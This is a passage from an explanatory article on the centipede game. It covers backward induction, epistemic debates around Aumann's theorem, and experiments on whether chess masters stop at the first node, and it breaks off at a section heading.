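# Chess masters and the centipede game: does strategic skill end cooperation early?

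## What is the centipede game, and why does theory say to stop at once?

The centipede game is a two-player game from game theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The players take turns choosing what to do with a shared pot of money. On each turn, a player can stop, which ends the game and gives that player the larger share of the pot, or pass, which makes the pot grow and gives the other player the same choice. Both know from the start how many turns there can be. According to standard theory, the first player should stop immediately, but hardly any ordinary people do so in experiments.

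Economists have argued for decades about whether that gap exists because most people cannot carry out the reasoning or because they see good reasons to ignore it. Chess masters seemed well suited to testing this, since they are practised at working out an opponent's replies. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, reported that 69 percent of their chess players stopped at once, as did every Grandmaster. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, a working paper published in a journal in 2011, had players at two American tournaments play the same kind of game, and none of the sixteen Grandmasters who moved first stopped at once. The two findings are hard to reconcile. The question matters beyond chess because, if better strategic reasoning makes people stop, it prevents cooperation that would have benefited both sides.

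### The six-node game

The chess experiments used a version with six nodes, or points where one player must choose. The first player chooses at nodes 1, 3 and 5, and the second chooses at nodes 2, 4 and 6. The amounts are in dollars.

| Where the game ends | Who chooses there | First player gets | Second player gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at node 1 | First | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stop at node 2 | Second | 2 | 8 | 10 |
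| Stop at node 3 | First | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Stop at node 4 | Second | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Stop at node 5 | First | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Stop at node 6 | Second | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Both pass throughout | – | 256 | 64 | 320 |

The payoffs in the table follow two rules: every pass doubles the pot, and whoever stops takes four fifths of it. A player who passes at any of the first five nodes gets half of what stopping would have paid if the other player stops next, but can get four times as much if the other player passes too. At node 6, the last move, the second player gives up $64 by passing, and the first player collects $256.

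### Working back from the last node

The argument works backward from node 6, where the second player gets $128 for stopping and $64 for passing, so a player who wants money stops. At node 5, the first player can stop for $64 or pass and get $32 when the second player stops at node 6, so the first player stops. At node 4, the second player can stop for $32 or pass and get $16 when the first player stops at node 5. By the same reasoning, the first player chooses between $16 and $8 at node 3, the second between $8 and $4 at node 2, and the first between $4 and $2 at node 1. Stopping pays twice as much as passing at every node, so the first player stops at node 1.

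Game theorists call this procedure backward induction. A player works out the best choice at the last move, takes that choice as given, and then does the same for each earlier move, back to the first.

Each of these steps is easy, but each earlier node adds a layer of expectations about the other player. Node 6 requires no view of the opponent. At node 5 the first player has to expect that the second will prefer $128 to $64. At node 4 the second player has to expect that the first player expects this, and by node 1 there are five such layers. El-Gamal, McKelvey and Palfrey (1991) state the premise behind this reasoning in *A Bayesian Sequential Experimental Study of Learning in Games*, which describes a three-node version with the same opening stakes of $4 and $1. The argument holds if it is common knowledge that both players are selfish and maximise their expected payoff, meaning that each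 knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Theorists dispute whether that condition can still hold once a player has passed.

The procedure produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium, an idea that grew out of work by the German economist Reinhard Selten in 1965. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice at every node where the player might have to move, including nodes that the plan itself keeps the game from reaching. A subgame is whatever remains of the game from some node onward. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are best replies to each other in the whole game and in every subgame. The six-node game has exactly one such equilibrium, in which the first player plans to stop at nodes 1, 3 and 5, and the second player plans to stop at nodes 2, 4 and 6.

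A player who intends to stop at node 1 still needs a plan for node 5. The case for stopping at node 1 depends on what would happen at node 2, the case for stopping at node 2 depends on what would happen at node 3, and so on through the later nodes.

### Why a weaker notion of equilibrium gives the same outcome

Nash equilibrium is a looser requirement than subgame perfection. It asks only that each player's strategy be a best reply to the other's in the game as a whole, so it admits more pairs of strategies. Suppose the second player plans to stop at node 2 but to pass at nodes 4 and 6. The first player still does best by stopping at node 1, since passing would bring $2 instead of $4. The second player's plan to pass later doesn't reduce their payoff, because play never reaches those nodes. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame-perfect, since a player who actually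 reached node 6 would not give up $64 by passing.

The extra equilibria differ only in what players would do at nodes they never reach, and all of them end at node 1. Any Nash equilibrium, even one in which players randomise, has a last node that play reaches with positive probability. The player there must stop for certain, because passing with any probability at nodes 1 to 5 would make a later node reachable, and at node 6 stopping pays more. If this last node came after node 1, the player at the node before it would sometimes pass and then receive half of what stopping would have paid. Passing there would not be a best reply, so the last node reached must be node 1.

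EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, a teaching page on experimental economics, concludes that the usual refinements of Nash equilibrium also predict stopping at once. A theorist who dislikes this prediction cannot avoid it by picking a different equilibrium, and has to question what the players want or what they expect of each other.

Even a small doubt that the other player will stop can make passing the better choice. Let *q* be the probability the first player assigns to the second player stopping at node 2. If the first player passes at node 1 and plans to stop at node 3, the expected payoff is 2*q* + 16(1 − *q*), or 16 − 14*q* dollars. Stopping at node 1 pays $4, so passing is better whenever *q* is below 6/7. A first player who cares only about money should therefore pass if they see more than a one-in-seven chance that the second player will pass too. Because the payoffs grow by the same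 proportion at each node, the same threshold applies through the fifth node.

In equilibrium, the first player stops at node 1 and the two players share $5, one sixty-fourth of the $320 they could have shared by playing to the end. Both would earn more than they do by stopping at node 1 if the game ended at node 3 or any later node. Economists call the equilibrium outcome Pareto-inferior, meaning that some other outcome would be better for everyone. In chess, by contrast, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so there is no joint gain for early aggression to waste.

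### Rosenthal's example and Binmore's name

The American game theorist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981 as an aside in an article on predatory pricing and the chain-store paradox. The paradox is a puzzle about whether a chain of shops should fight a series of local competitors when backward induction implies that fighting is pointless. According to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Rosenthal meant the game to illustrate how counter-intuitive backward induction can be.

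The British economist Ken Binmore named the game later, in 1987. Hu and colleagues trace the name to a variant of his with 100 nodes, but according to EconPort the original game had a hundred moves. The name also suits the usual diagram of the game, a long horizontal line with a short leg hanging from every node. In the version EconPort describes, each player gets 1 if the game stops at once and 100 if they pass to the end, which makes the advice to stop look even stranger. The extra length does not weaken the formal argument, because a player can work back from node 100 as validly as from node 6.

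### What ordinary people do

Theorists argued about this for a decade before Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), ran what Hu and colleagues identify as the first experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). Levitt and colleagues quote McKelvey and Palfrey as having deliberately looked for a setting in which Nash equilibrium should do as badly as possible.

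*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 138 students from Caltech and Pasadena City College for seven sessions and sat them at networked computers. Each student played either Red, who moved first, or Blue for the whole session. Every Red met every Blue exactly once, so nobody could use what they had learned about an opponent or build a reputation with one. The basic version had four nodes, and the pots began at 40 cents and 10 cents and doubled with each pass. Other sessions used six nodes or larger payoffs. The students took their winnings home in cash.

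The players probably understood the rules. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (Westveld and Hoff, 2010), which reanalysed the four-node games at basic stakes, reports that the experimenters read the instructions aloud, ran a practice session, and set a quiz and corrected it. The experimenters did not teach anyone the best strategy.

According to EconPort, the first player stopped at the first node in 7 percent of four-node games, 1 percent of six-node games, and 15 percent of high-payoff games. In theory, all three figures should be 100 percent. Money does seem to matter, since the stopping rate doubled when the stakes rose, but 85 percent of first players still passed. The six-node figure is the closest comparison for the chess experiments, which also used six nodes, though their opening stake was ten times the basic version's 40 cents.

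After the first node, people became more likely to stop as the pot grew. Westveld and Hoff find that most of the 281 four-node games they examined ended at node 2 or node 3. In a few games, the Blue player passed even at the last node, accepting $1.60 when stopping would have paid $3.20. No belief about an opponent can explain that choice, because the opponent has no further move. By the magazine's count, nine of the 138 students passed at the last node, and only one stopped at every opportunity.

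Passing was not foolish, judged by the takings. The magazine reckons that a first player who followed the theory would have left with $7: ten games at 40 cents, and $3 for turning up. One student left with $75 for less than an hour's work. (The comparison is somewhat loose. Ten games of the basic version could pay at most $67 including the fee, so the $75 must have come from a session with more nodes or higher stakes.)

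With practice, the students moved toward the early stop that theory predicts. Westveld and Hoff fitted a line to the four-node games and found that each additional game a student had played brought the ending forward by 0.067 of a node on average. To check that this was more than noise, they shuffled the order of the games a thousand times, keeping fixed who had played whom and how each game had ended. No shuffled order produced a decline as steep as the real one. The drift is real but slow, at about six tenths of a node over ten games. If the trend stayed linear, games that typically end at node 2 or 3 would take something like fifteen to thirty rounds to reach a stop at node 1, but ten rounds of data are too few to show whether it would. Individual players did not all follow the average trend. The magazine describes some who began to stop sooner after losing out to an early stop, and others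 who played with no visible pattern throughout.

Many laboratories have since repeated the experiment. Hu and colleagues list replications with longer and shorter games, different kinds of subjects, different payoff schemes and more than two players, and players departed from equilibrium in all of these settings. How quickly play drifts towards the first node is less settled. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the original design, with ten rounds and anonymous rotating partners, and found that the drift was somewhat faster than in the original.

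### Why turn to chess players?

A low first-node stopping rate is very weak evidence about why people pass. They may not see the backward argument. They may see it but doubt that the other player does, in which case the one-in-seven calculation above favors passing. Or they may care about something besides their own winnings, such as fairness, or dislike seeing a large pot go to waste. McKelvey and Palfrey combined the last two explanations, arguing that a small chance of facing an altruist can make it worthwhile for a selfish player to pass early on. All of these reasons could be present in a room full of students, and they would lead to the same choice.

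Chess offered a way to remove some of them, partly because chess players have a public measure of skill. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) and the United States Chess Federation rank players by the Elo method, which turns tournament results into a single number. A player's rating rises when they do better than the ratings predicted and falls when they do worse. In the standard formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated 200 points higher should therefore average about 0.76 points per game.

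Chess titles are based on ratings and results in selected tournaments. The highest title is Grandmaster, whose holders typically have ratings above 2,500, according to Levitt and colleagues. International Masters are usually rated above 2,400 and Masters above 2,200, while a strong club player is rated about 1,800. By the Elo formula, a Grandmaster rated 2,500 should take about 98 percent of the points from that club player. Ratings measure skill much more finely than anything available for students, so researchers can test whether stopping becomes more common as skill rises.

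Researchers hoped that testing chess players would rule out two of the explanations for passing. The first is that players can't reason far enough ahead. Professional chess players work through their opponents' possible replies every day, so they should find six nodes trivial, and Palacios-Huerta and Volij call backward induction "second nature" to expert players. The second is that players doubt their opponent's ability to reason ahead. A Grandmaster who knows that the opponent also plays chess has much less reason for that doubt, and so less reason to gamble on a pass. Levitt and colleagues were sceptical of the centipede game as a test, but they agreed that pairing chess players with each other arguably gave backward induction its best chance to emerge.

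Chess is still an imperfect match for the centipede game. It has no growing pot, and its players cannot both gain by trusting each other, so skill at chess may reveal nothing about how someone treats a stranger when both could gain. An Elo rating also doesn't measure how much a person minds giving up $320. The experiment is therefore more informative if Grandmasters keep passing than if they stop at once. If they pass as readily as students, an inability to see six moves ahead can hardly be the reason they pass. If they stop at once, the cause could be either their foresight or their opinion of one another.

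## Does being rational commit a player to stopping at the first move?

In the six-node game, a preference for more money determines only the last choice. At every earlier node, the better choice depends on what the other player will do next, so a perfectly rational player may still not know whether to stop. Theorists can conclude that two rational players will stop at node 1 only by adding assumptions about what the players know about each other. *Backward induction in games* recounts that in the late 1980s critics began to call those assumptions implausible or even incoherent.

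### Aumann's theorem

The best-known defence of backward induction is a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). It applies to games of perfect information, in which everyone can see the whole position, as in chess but not in poker. If the players' rationality is common knowledge in such a game, play reaches the backward-induction outcome, which in the centipede game is a stop at node 1.

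The theorem depends on exact meanings for "rational" and "know". Capretta (2007) defines both terms in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* while verifying the proof with Coq, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. A player is rational if, at each of their nodes, they do not know of another strategy that would pay them more from there on. This is a weak requirement, because a player who cannot tell whether passing will pay more than stopping counts as rational whichever they choose.

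Knowledge is a much stronger requirement. The model consists of possible states of the world, and each state fixes the players' strategies and everything they know. A player knows a fact if it holds in every state that they cannot rule out. The actual state is always one of these, so nobody can know something false. Players also know every logical consequence of what they know. The theorem requires every layer of common knowledge to be this strict. Capretta rejects an earlier computer version of the theorem because it implied that rationality was enough without any common knowledge of it, a claim he calls "patently false".

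If rationality is common knowledge in the six-node game, it is also common knowledge that the second player would stop at node 6, because both players can work this out and both know that both can. The first player therefore knows that passing at node 5 would pay less than stopping, and would stop there. That becomes common knowledge too, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier node, back to a stop at node 1. This is ordinary backward induction, except that each player knows what the other would do, rather than just expecting it, and so cannot be wrong about it.

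The proof concerns choices at nodes that both players know play will never reach, and Aumann had to explain what rationality means there. He used a sentence about chess, which Bilal (2019) quotes in *Counterfactual conditional analysis using the Centipede Game*: "If White pushes his pawn, Black's queen is trapped." Under what logicians call the material reading, the sentence is true whenever White doesn't push the pawn, even if pushing it would not have trapped the queen. Aumann needed a different reading, in which we imagine that White pushes the pawn and check whether the queen is trapped. Likewise, a player's plan for node 5 must be rational even if the player knows the game will end at node 1. Aumann called this more demanding version substantive rationality.

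### What would a pass reveal?

Suppose the first player passes at node 1. By the theorem, the game would never reach node 2 if the players' rationality were common knowledge. The second player therefore learns that some part of this assumption is false, but the argument for stopping at node 2 depends on it.

*Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), an article in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, lists several conclusions the second player might draw if the first player passes at node 1. The first player may be irrational, or may be rational but doubt that the second player is, or doubt that the second player believes the first to be rational. Any of these could make the first player more likely to pass again at node 3, and if that is likely enough, the second player should pass at node 2. The first player can foresee this before moving, and so has less reason to stop at node 1.

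Ken Binmore, who named the game, first raised this objection in 1987. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen after leaving it. But leaving it would be irrational, and he thinks the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when they plan their replies. A good model of a player therefore has to allow for irrational behaviour too. Binmore accepts that Aumann's conclusion follows from the premises, but disputes whether Aumann has analysed the right model.

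The economist Kaushik Basu turned the objection into an impossibility result in 1990, which Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, summarise. Basu set four requirements for a theory of rational play:

- Players maximise their payoff wherever they have to choose.
- They start out certain that the other player is rational, and remain certain until they see a move that no rational strategy contains.
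- After seeing such a move, they can no longer rule out anything that player might do.
- If a course of action could pay at least as much as the theory's recommendation might, the theory must allow it.

The conflict appears even in a game with only the first three nodes of the six-node game, where a pass at node 3 ends play with $8 for the first player and $32 for the second. If the theory requires stopping at node 1, a first player who passes there is irrational by its standard. The second player then cannot rule out another pass at node 3, and may pass at node 2 in the hope of getting $32. But in that case the first player could stop at node 3 and collect $16, four times the payoff from stopping at node 1, so the theory has to allow the pass at node 1.

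If the theory allows a rational first player to pass at node 1, passing there is no longer a sign of irrationality. The second player remains certain that the first is rational and will stop at node 3 for $16 rather than settle for $8. The second player therefore stops at node 2, which leaves the first player with $2. This makes passing at node 1 a mistake, so the theory should not have allowed it.

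In related work from 1993, Philip Reny defined what it would take for players to remain certain of each other's rationality, and of that certainty, at every relevant node. According to Dekel and Gul, he proved that this is impossible outside a rare class of games. Cristina Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988) also links several paradoxes to the assumption that rationality is common knowledge.

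Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, questioned the backward induction argument for games with repeated rounds, in which each player can cooperate or defect. The usual argument assumes that two initially rational players believe they will still be rational in later rounds, which Pettit and Sugden thought unjustified. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) replies with a weaker assumption, that the players do not believe they will be irrational later. This reply relies on presumptions that a player may revoke, so it seems fragile in the centipede game, where an unexpected pass could make a player revoke one.

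### Aumann's way round the objection

Aumann thought the objection unsound, but he also found a proof for the centipede game that avoids it. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) requires players to choose rationally only at the nodes that play reaches, instead of at every node. He calls this material rationality. Common knowledge of material rationality guarantees the backward-induction outcome in the centipede game, though not in every game.

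The proof starts with the latest node that play reaches in any state where material rationality is common knowledge. Suppose it were node 4. Then in some such state the first player passes at node 3 and the second player stops at node 4. The first player knows that play will go no further than node 4, so he knows at node 3 that he will earn $8 by passing and would earn $16 by stopping. A rational player would not pass, so node 4 cannot be the latest node. The same argument rules out nodes 2, 3, 5 and 6 (for node 6 it also uses the fact that a rational second player stops there), which leaves only node 1. Aumann's payoffs differ from those in the chess experiments, but each player ranks the possible endings in the same order in both games, and the result depends only on the ranking.

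Aumann judges a choice by what the player knows when making it. If he judged it only by what the player knew at the start, his theorem would fail, and he gives a three-node example in which both players are rational by that standard and both pass. Samet (2014), in *On the Dispensable Role of Time in Games of Perfect Information*, showed how to restate Aumann's condition using only knowledge from before the game. A player fails the condition if play reaches a node and the player already knew that, if it did, another strategy would pay more than the one they are using.

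The charge that the theorem is circular does not apply to the 1998 proof, which does not depend on what anyone would believe after an unexpected pass. The proof is less helpful to a player deciding what to do. It shows that passing at node 1 is incompatible with common knowledge of rationality, but not that passing would earn less than stopping, because it assumes nothing about how the second player would respond. Binmore had already complained that arguments for an immediate stop leave out what the first player believes would happen after a pass. He points out that stopping is not the best choice if that player thinks a second pass is likely enough.

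Binmore prefers a different Nash equilibrium. In it the first player still stops at once, but the second player would pass at node 2 just often enough to leave the first player indifferent between stopping and passing. That probability is 1/3 in his three-node example and 1/7 in the six-node game. A first player facing such an opponent can pass without being irrational.

### How much do the players have to know?

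Backward induction requires less than common knowledge of rationality. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter (1997) identified the weakest condition on rationality and knowledge that guarantees it across all games with the same order of moves. Each player must be rational and know that later players will be rational and will have the same kind of knowledge about those who move after them, but doesn't need to know anything about the players who have already moved.

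So when backward induction fails, either the first player is irrational or they do not know whether everyone will act rationally later. This distinction is useful to experimenters because a first player who passes may be rational but unsure of this.

Balkenborg and Winter assign each node to a separate player in their model and do not regard this as a serious restriction. In the centipede game, though, the same person chooses at nodes 1, 3 and 5, so the second player has to know about the future rationality of the player who has just passed. Dekel and Gul find that Aumann's 1995 proof and two other formal defences share an "ignore the past" feature: players treat earlier departures from the predicted path as irrelevant to what comes next. They connect this with Selten's 1975 suggestion that such departures are mistakes a player is unlikely to repeat.

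Whether that is reasonable depends on the kind of departure. A chess master who leaves a queen undefended has probably slipped, and an opponent would be unwise to count on it happening again. But a player who gives up a sure $4 in a game this simple may well have done it on purpose and may do it again at node 3.

Elchanan Ben-Porath worked out what follows if players are certain of each other's rationality at the start but can change their minds after a surprise. Dekel and Gul describe his answer as a procedure for deleting strategies. It first deletes every strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. It then repeatedly deletes strategies that always do worse than some alternative, until no such strategies remain.

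In the six-node game, this procedure removes only one plan for each player. The second player will not plan to pass at every node, because stopping at node 6 pays more. The first player can anticipate that, and so will not plan to pass at node 5. All the other plans survive, and the game can end at any of the first five nodes. The second player might start out certain that the first will stop at node 1, then see a pass and come to expect passes through node 5. It would then make sense for the second player to hold out for the $128 at node 6. A first player who thinks the second might reason this way has good reason to pass at node 1.

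Asheim (1999), in *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction*, describes the difference between the two results in terms of when players believe in each other's rationality. Backward induction follows if it is common ground that they believe in it in every subgame, including those after an unexpected move, whereas Ben-Porath's weaker conclusion follows if it is common ground only that they believe in it at the outset.

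The critics doubt that a player who sees the other pass would still trust that player's rationality. Aumann replies that his theorem doesn't need this trust to survive a pass, because no one passes under his premise of common knowledge of rationality. The theorem seems sound, but people playing strangers can't meet that premise. Aumann himself cautions that knowledge must mean absolute certainty, and that even belief with probability 1 is not enough. People have only beliefs about their opponents, and these can turn out to be wrong. According to Balkenborg and Winter, Aumann had pointed out in 1992 that even a small lack of common knowledge of rationality can lead to outcomes far from the backward-induction one.

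### One chance in seven

Robert Rosenthal, who invented the game, argued in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981) that a player should treat such a game as a one-person decision problem. The player assigns a probability to every later choice, rather than assuming it is certain, and works backward from the last node using those estimates. A player can do this without error and still decide to pass.

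The table shows, in dollars, what the player choosing at each node can get.

| Node | Stop now | Pass, and the other player stops | Pass, the other player passes, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 128 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 | 256 (the game ends after the other player's pass) |

The one-in-seven threshold for passing at node 1 holds in every row, because each row is double the one above. Let *p* be the probability that the other player passes. If stopping pays *s*, passing pays either *s*/2 or 4*s*, and passing is better when

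(1 − *p*)*s*/2 + 4*ps* > *s*.

The *s* cancels, leaving *p* > 1/7 at all five nodes. At node 5, however, *p* is the chance that the second player will give up $64 at node 6 and get nothing in return. A first player who is sure that the second cares only about money should therefore put that chance at zero.

The one-in-seven figure assumes that the first player plans to stop at the next opportunity. If the second player might keep passing, an even smaller chance is enough. If the second player will either stop at node 2 or pass at nodes 2 and 4, the first player can plan to stop at node 5 for $64, and passing at node 1 is better when the chance that the second player passes is above 1 in 31. If the second player will either stop at node 2 or pass at every node, the first player could collect $256, and the threshold drops to 1 in 127. Models with a few altruists in the population use such small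 probabilities.

A player who dislikes risk needs a higher *p* to justify passing. For example, a player might care equally about every doubling of their winnings, so that going from $4 to $8 matters as much as going from $8 to $16. By passing, this player loses one doubling if the other player stops and gains two if the other player passes, so they should pass only if *p* is above 1/3. That threshold is higher than 1 in 7, but it still allows a lot of doubt about the opponent.

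This arithmetic is consistent with Aumann's theorem. A first player who sees a one-in-seven chance that the second player will pass at node 2 does not know that the second player will stop, so the theorem's premise does not hold.

### What could skill at chess contribute?

Expert chess players should find the solution easily and expect another expert to find it too, but they can do so without being certain that the opponent will act on it. A Grandmaster may be sure that another Grandmaster understands the game and still see a one-in-seven chance of a pass, because the other might have made the same calculation and decided to gamble. Two such players could both pass without either making an error. The claim that chess players come close to meeting Aumann's conditions therefore concerns their beliefs about each other as well as their ability to calculate.

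A skilled chess player may also care about the other player's money. If the first player passes at node 1 and the opponent then stops, the first player gives up $2 and the opponent gains $7. The ratio is the same at every node, including the last, where the second player gives up $64 and the first gains $224. A player who values a dollar for the opponent at more than two sevenths of a dollar for themselves should therefore pass at every node, even when certain that the opponent will stop at the next one. Such a player could understand the backward argument for stopping and still have reason to pass.

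A stop at node 1 is also hard to interpret. A first player who wants to maximise average winnings has reason to stop there if they are more than six sevenths sure that the opponent will stop at node 2 and expect no long run of passes otherwise. They don't need Aumann's endless layers of knowledge, and could become that sure just by watching other people stop, without reasoning back from node 6.

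## What did the 2009 study of chess players find?

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had pairs of chess players play the six-node game once at tournaments in Spain. In the laboratory, chess players and students played it ten times, and the researchers varied whether they faced chess players or students. The 69 percent and 100 percent figures come from the tournaments, where everyone faced another chess player, so only the laboratory games can show whether people play differently against a more or less skilled opponent.

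### The tournament games

The researchers recruited players at tournaments in Benasque, León and Sestao. Causal Methods' *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching page based on the study's data, counts 211 pairs. According to Levitt and colleagues, the players knew they were facing another chess player and would play only once, so nobody could hope for a reward in a later game. When Levitt and colleagues copied the design in America, they kept partners anonymous and in separate rooms.

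The results depend on the first player's title:

| First player | Pairs | Average rating | Stopped at node 1 | Games that ended later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 26 | 2,513 | 26 (100%) | None |
| International Master | 29 | 2,412 | 22 (76%) | 5 at node 2, 2 at node 3 |
| FIDE Master | 15 | 2,324 | 11 (73%) | 3 at node 2, 1 at node 3 |
| Everyone else | 141 | 2,145 | 86 or 87 (about 61%) | 54 or 55 |

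FIDE Master is the title below International Master. "Everyone else" means 130 players with no title and 11 with a women's title or the lower title of Candidate Master. This group's figure can be calculated from the others, since 69 percent of 211 games is 145 or 146, and the three groups of masters account for 59 of those.

Students at the University of the Basque Country also played the game once. Causal Methods reports that 7.5 percent of them stopped at node 1 and that their games ended most often at node 3 (35 percent).

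Chess players differed more from students than stronger chess players did from weaker ones. Even the lowest-rated group stopped about eight times as often as the students. The chess players had an average rating of 2,145, well above the 1,800 of a strong club player, so the tournaments can't show what casual players would do.

Among the masters, only Grandmasters clearly differ from the group ranked just below them in how often they stopped. Causal Methods finds no detectable difference between International Masters and FIDE Masters (p = 0.85). Between Grandmasters and International Masters the p-value is 0.007, so a gap this large would be rare if both groups stopped equally often. The test uses an approximation that is doubtful for such small groups, but an exact calculation still gives about 0.01. The gap between International and FIDE Masters, taken together, and everyone else is less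 certain, because chance alone would produce one that size about one time in ten.

All 26 Grandmasters stopped, but a group that stopped 90 percent of the time would do the same about once in fifteen tries. Ratings don't explain the difference between Grandmasters and International Masters very well either. Eleven of the Grandmasters were rated below 2,500, including one at 2,378, lower than the average International Master, while an International Master rated 2,487 passed. Players keep the Grandmaster title for life even if their rating falls, so stopping may be linked to something about Grandmasters other than current playing strength, or their perfect record may be partly luck.

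Players gave up a lot of money by stopping early. None of the 70 games begun by a Grandmaster, International Master or FIDE Master went beyond node 3, and those 70 pairs earned a total of $435. Two pairs who passed at every node would have earned a total of $640.

### Would passing have paid?

A player who stops at node 1 wins more on average only if the opponent's chance of stopping at node 2 is above six in seven, or about 86 percent. The tournament results suggest that the real chance was lower.

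Eleven of the International Masters and FIDE Masters passed at node 1. In eight of those games the second player stopped at node 2, which left the first player with $2. In the other three the second player passed, and the first player then stopped at node 3 and took $16. The eleven who passed at node 1 therefore averaged $5.82, against $4 for those who stopped there. This average is fragile, because it would have been $3.27 if two of the three second players who passed had stopped instead.

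The whole sample supports the same conclusion, though less directly. If second players stop at node 2 as often as first players stopped at node 1, which was 69 percent of the time, a first player who passes and plans to stop at node 3 can expect about $6.30. Second players may behave differently because they have just seen their opponent pass, but in the eleven games above they stopped 73 percent of the time, which is close to 69 percent and well below 86 percent.

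If anything, the Grandmasters had less reason than most players to expect their opponents to stop the game. Of their 26 opponents, 22 had no title and ratings between 2,005 and 2,248, and only two were Grandmasters. On average, the Grandmasters were rated about 375 points above their opponents, enough to score roughly 90 percent of the points at chess. Even a Grandmaster who knew nothing about an opponent would have known that most tournament players have no title.

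So the Grandmasters' perfect record is hard to explain if they wanted the highest average winnings and judged their opponents correctly. They may have overestimated how often other chess players stop. They may also have disliked the risk, since a player who values every doubling of the winnings equally would need a one in three chance of a pass in return, and the chance was just short of that, at 31 percent.

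Chess players may also stop early out of habit, because they learn to assume that the opponent will find the best reply and not to play a move in the hope of a mistake. Stopping at node 1 guarantees $4, while the worst result of passing is $2, so a player who always guards against the worst reply will stop immediately, whether or not they think the opponent is rational.

Under Aumann's theorem, common knowledge of rationality would have ended all 211 games at the first node, but 65 or 66 continued. Levitt and colleagues quote Palacios-Huerta and Volij as saying that chess players don't depart from common knowledge of rationality even by the minimal amount that could lead a rational player to pass. That seems too strong for everyone at these tournaments. It may be closer to the truth for Grandmasters, but most of them were playing against people from the group that passed about four times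 in ten.

### The laboratory games

In the laboratory, Palacios-Huerta and Volij had each person play ten games and rematched the partners at random. Students played students, chess players played chess players, and the two groups also played each other.

When students played each other, 3 percent of games ended at node 1, according to the blog Futility Closet (2013). That is lower than the 7.5 percent among students who played once, so repeated play against other students apparently did not make them more likely to stop there. Palacios-Huerta and Volij report that games between students and chess players ended at node 1 ten times as often as games between students, which implies a rate of about 30 percent.

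Chess players who played each other quickly settled on stopping at the first node. Levitt and colleagues note that the players stopped there less often against students.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij conclude that players' choices depend on their own rationality and how rational they think the opponent is, "rather than altruism or other forms of social preferences". By social preferences they mean caring about the other player's payoff as well as one's own. The laboratory games support their claim about beliefs better than their claim about altruism.

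The most telling result is that chess players stopped less often against students than against each other. Skill at backward induction alone can't explain this difference, because a chess player can work back from node 6 equally well against either opponent. A habit of guarding against the worst reply can't explain it either, since the worst result of passing is $2 in both cases, though that habit may still explain some of the stopping.

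Beliefs about the opponent explain the difference. If a student will stop at node 2 only 30 percent of the time, a chess player who passes at node 1 and plans to stop at node 3 can expect about $11.80. A selfish, skilled player who expects the student to pass should therefore pass too, so strategic skill doesn't lead to an early stop here.

Chess players passed less often when facing other chess players than when facing students, and altruism is a poor explanation for this. People tend to be more generous to members of their own group, so altruistic chess players should have passed more often to each other. One could still argue that facing another chess player makes the game feel like a contest, and that this feeling outweighs group loyalty.

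### What else could have changed the students' play?

The students' results also fit the study's interpretation, but they leave more room for other explanations. Being told about their opponents did not teach the students backward induction, so a simple inability to see the argument can't explain why they played so differently against chess players. But they might have thought harder when they expected to play an expert, because they had more reason to work out the expert's likely move. In doing so, they may have noticed an argument for stopping that they would have missed against another student.

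Experience could also have produced much of the change. A student who passes at node 1 and sees a chess player stop at node 2 gets $2 instead of $4. After a few such games, the student can decide to stop at node 1 without thinking about the opponent's rationality. Over ten games, this learning would look much like a belief that chess players reason well. The first game against a chess player is a better test, because the student has been told about the opponent but has not yet lost money to a chess player.

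The same problem affects the games between chess players. If they had begun with common knowledge of each other's rationality, they would have stopped at node 1 from the first game. That they instead converged rapidly on stopping there suggests that some of them began by passing and changed their minds when they saw what other chess players did. Beliefs still matter in this explanation, but they come from watching people play, and the players need not have reasoned about rationality.

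Students may also have felt less generous towards chess players. Unlike the chess players, they stopped more often against people from outside their own group, as they would if they cared more about fellow students. A student might also think that a chess expert is out to win and deserves no favours. In that case, both the student's concern for the opponent's payoff and the student's prediction of the opponent's next move would have changed, and a stop at node 1 could result from either change.

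These explanations can account for only a limited change, since even against chess players about seven games in ten went past the first node. Some students may have doubted that a chess player would stop, or hoped that their opponent would be willing to gamble. Others may have cared enough about the opponent's winnings to pass whoever the opponent was, so the results don't show that altruism plays no part among students. The evidence is firmer for the Grandmasters. If they understood the game, none of the 26 can have cared enough about the other chess player's winnings to pass.

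### Beliefs about opponents in another game

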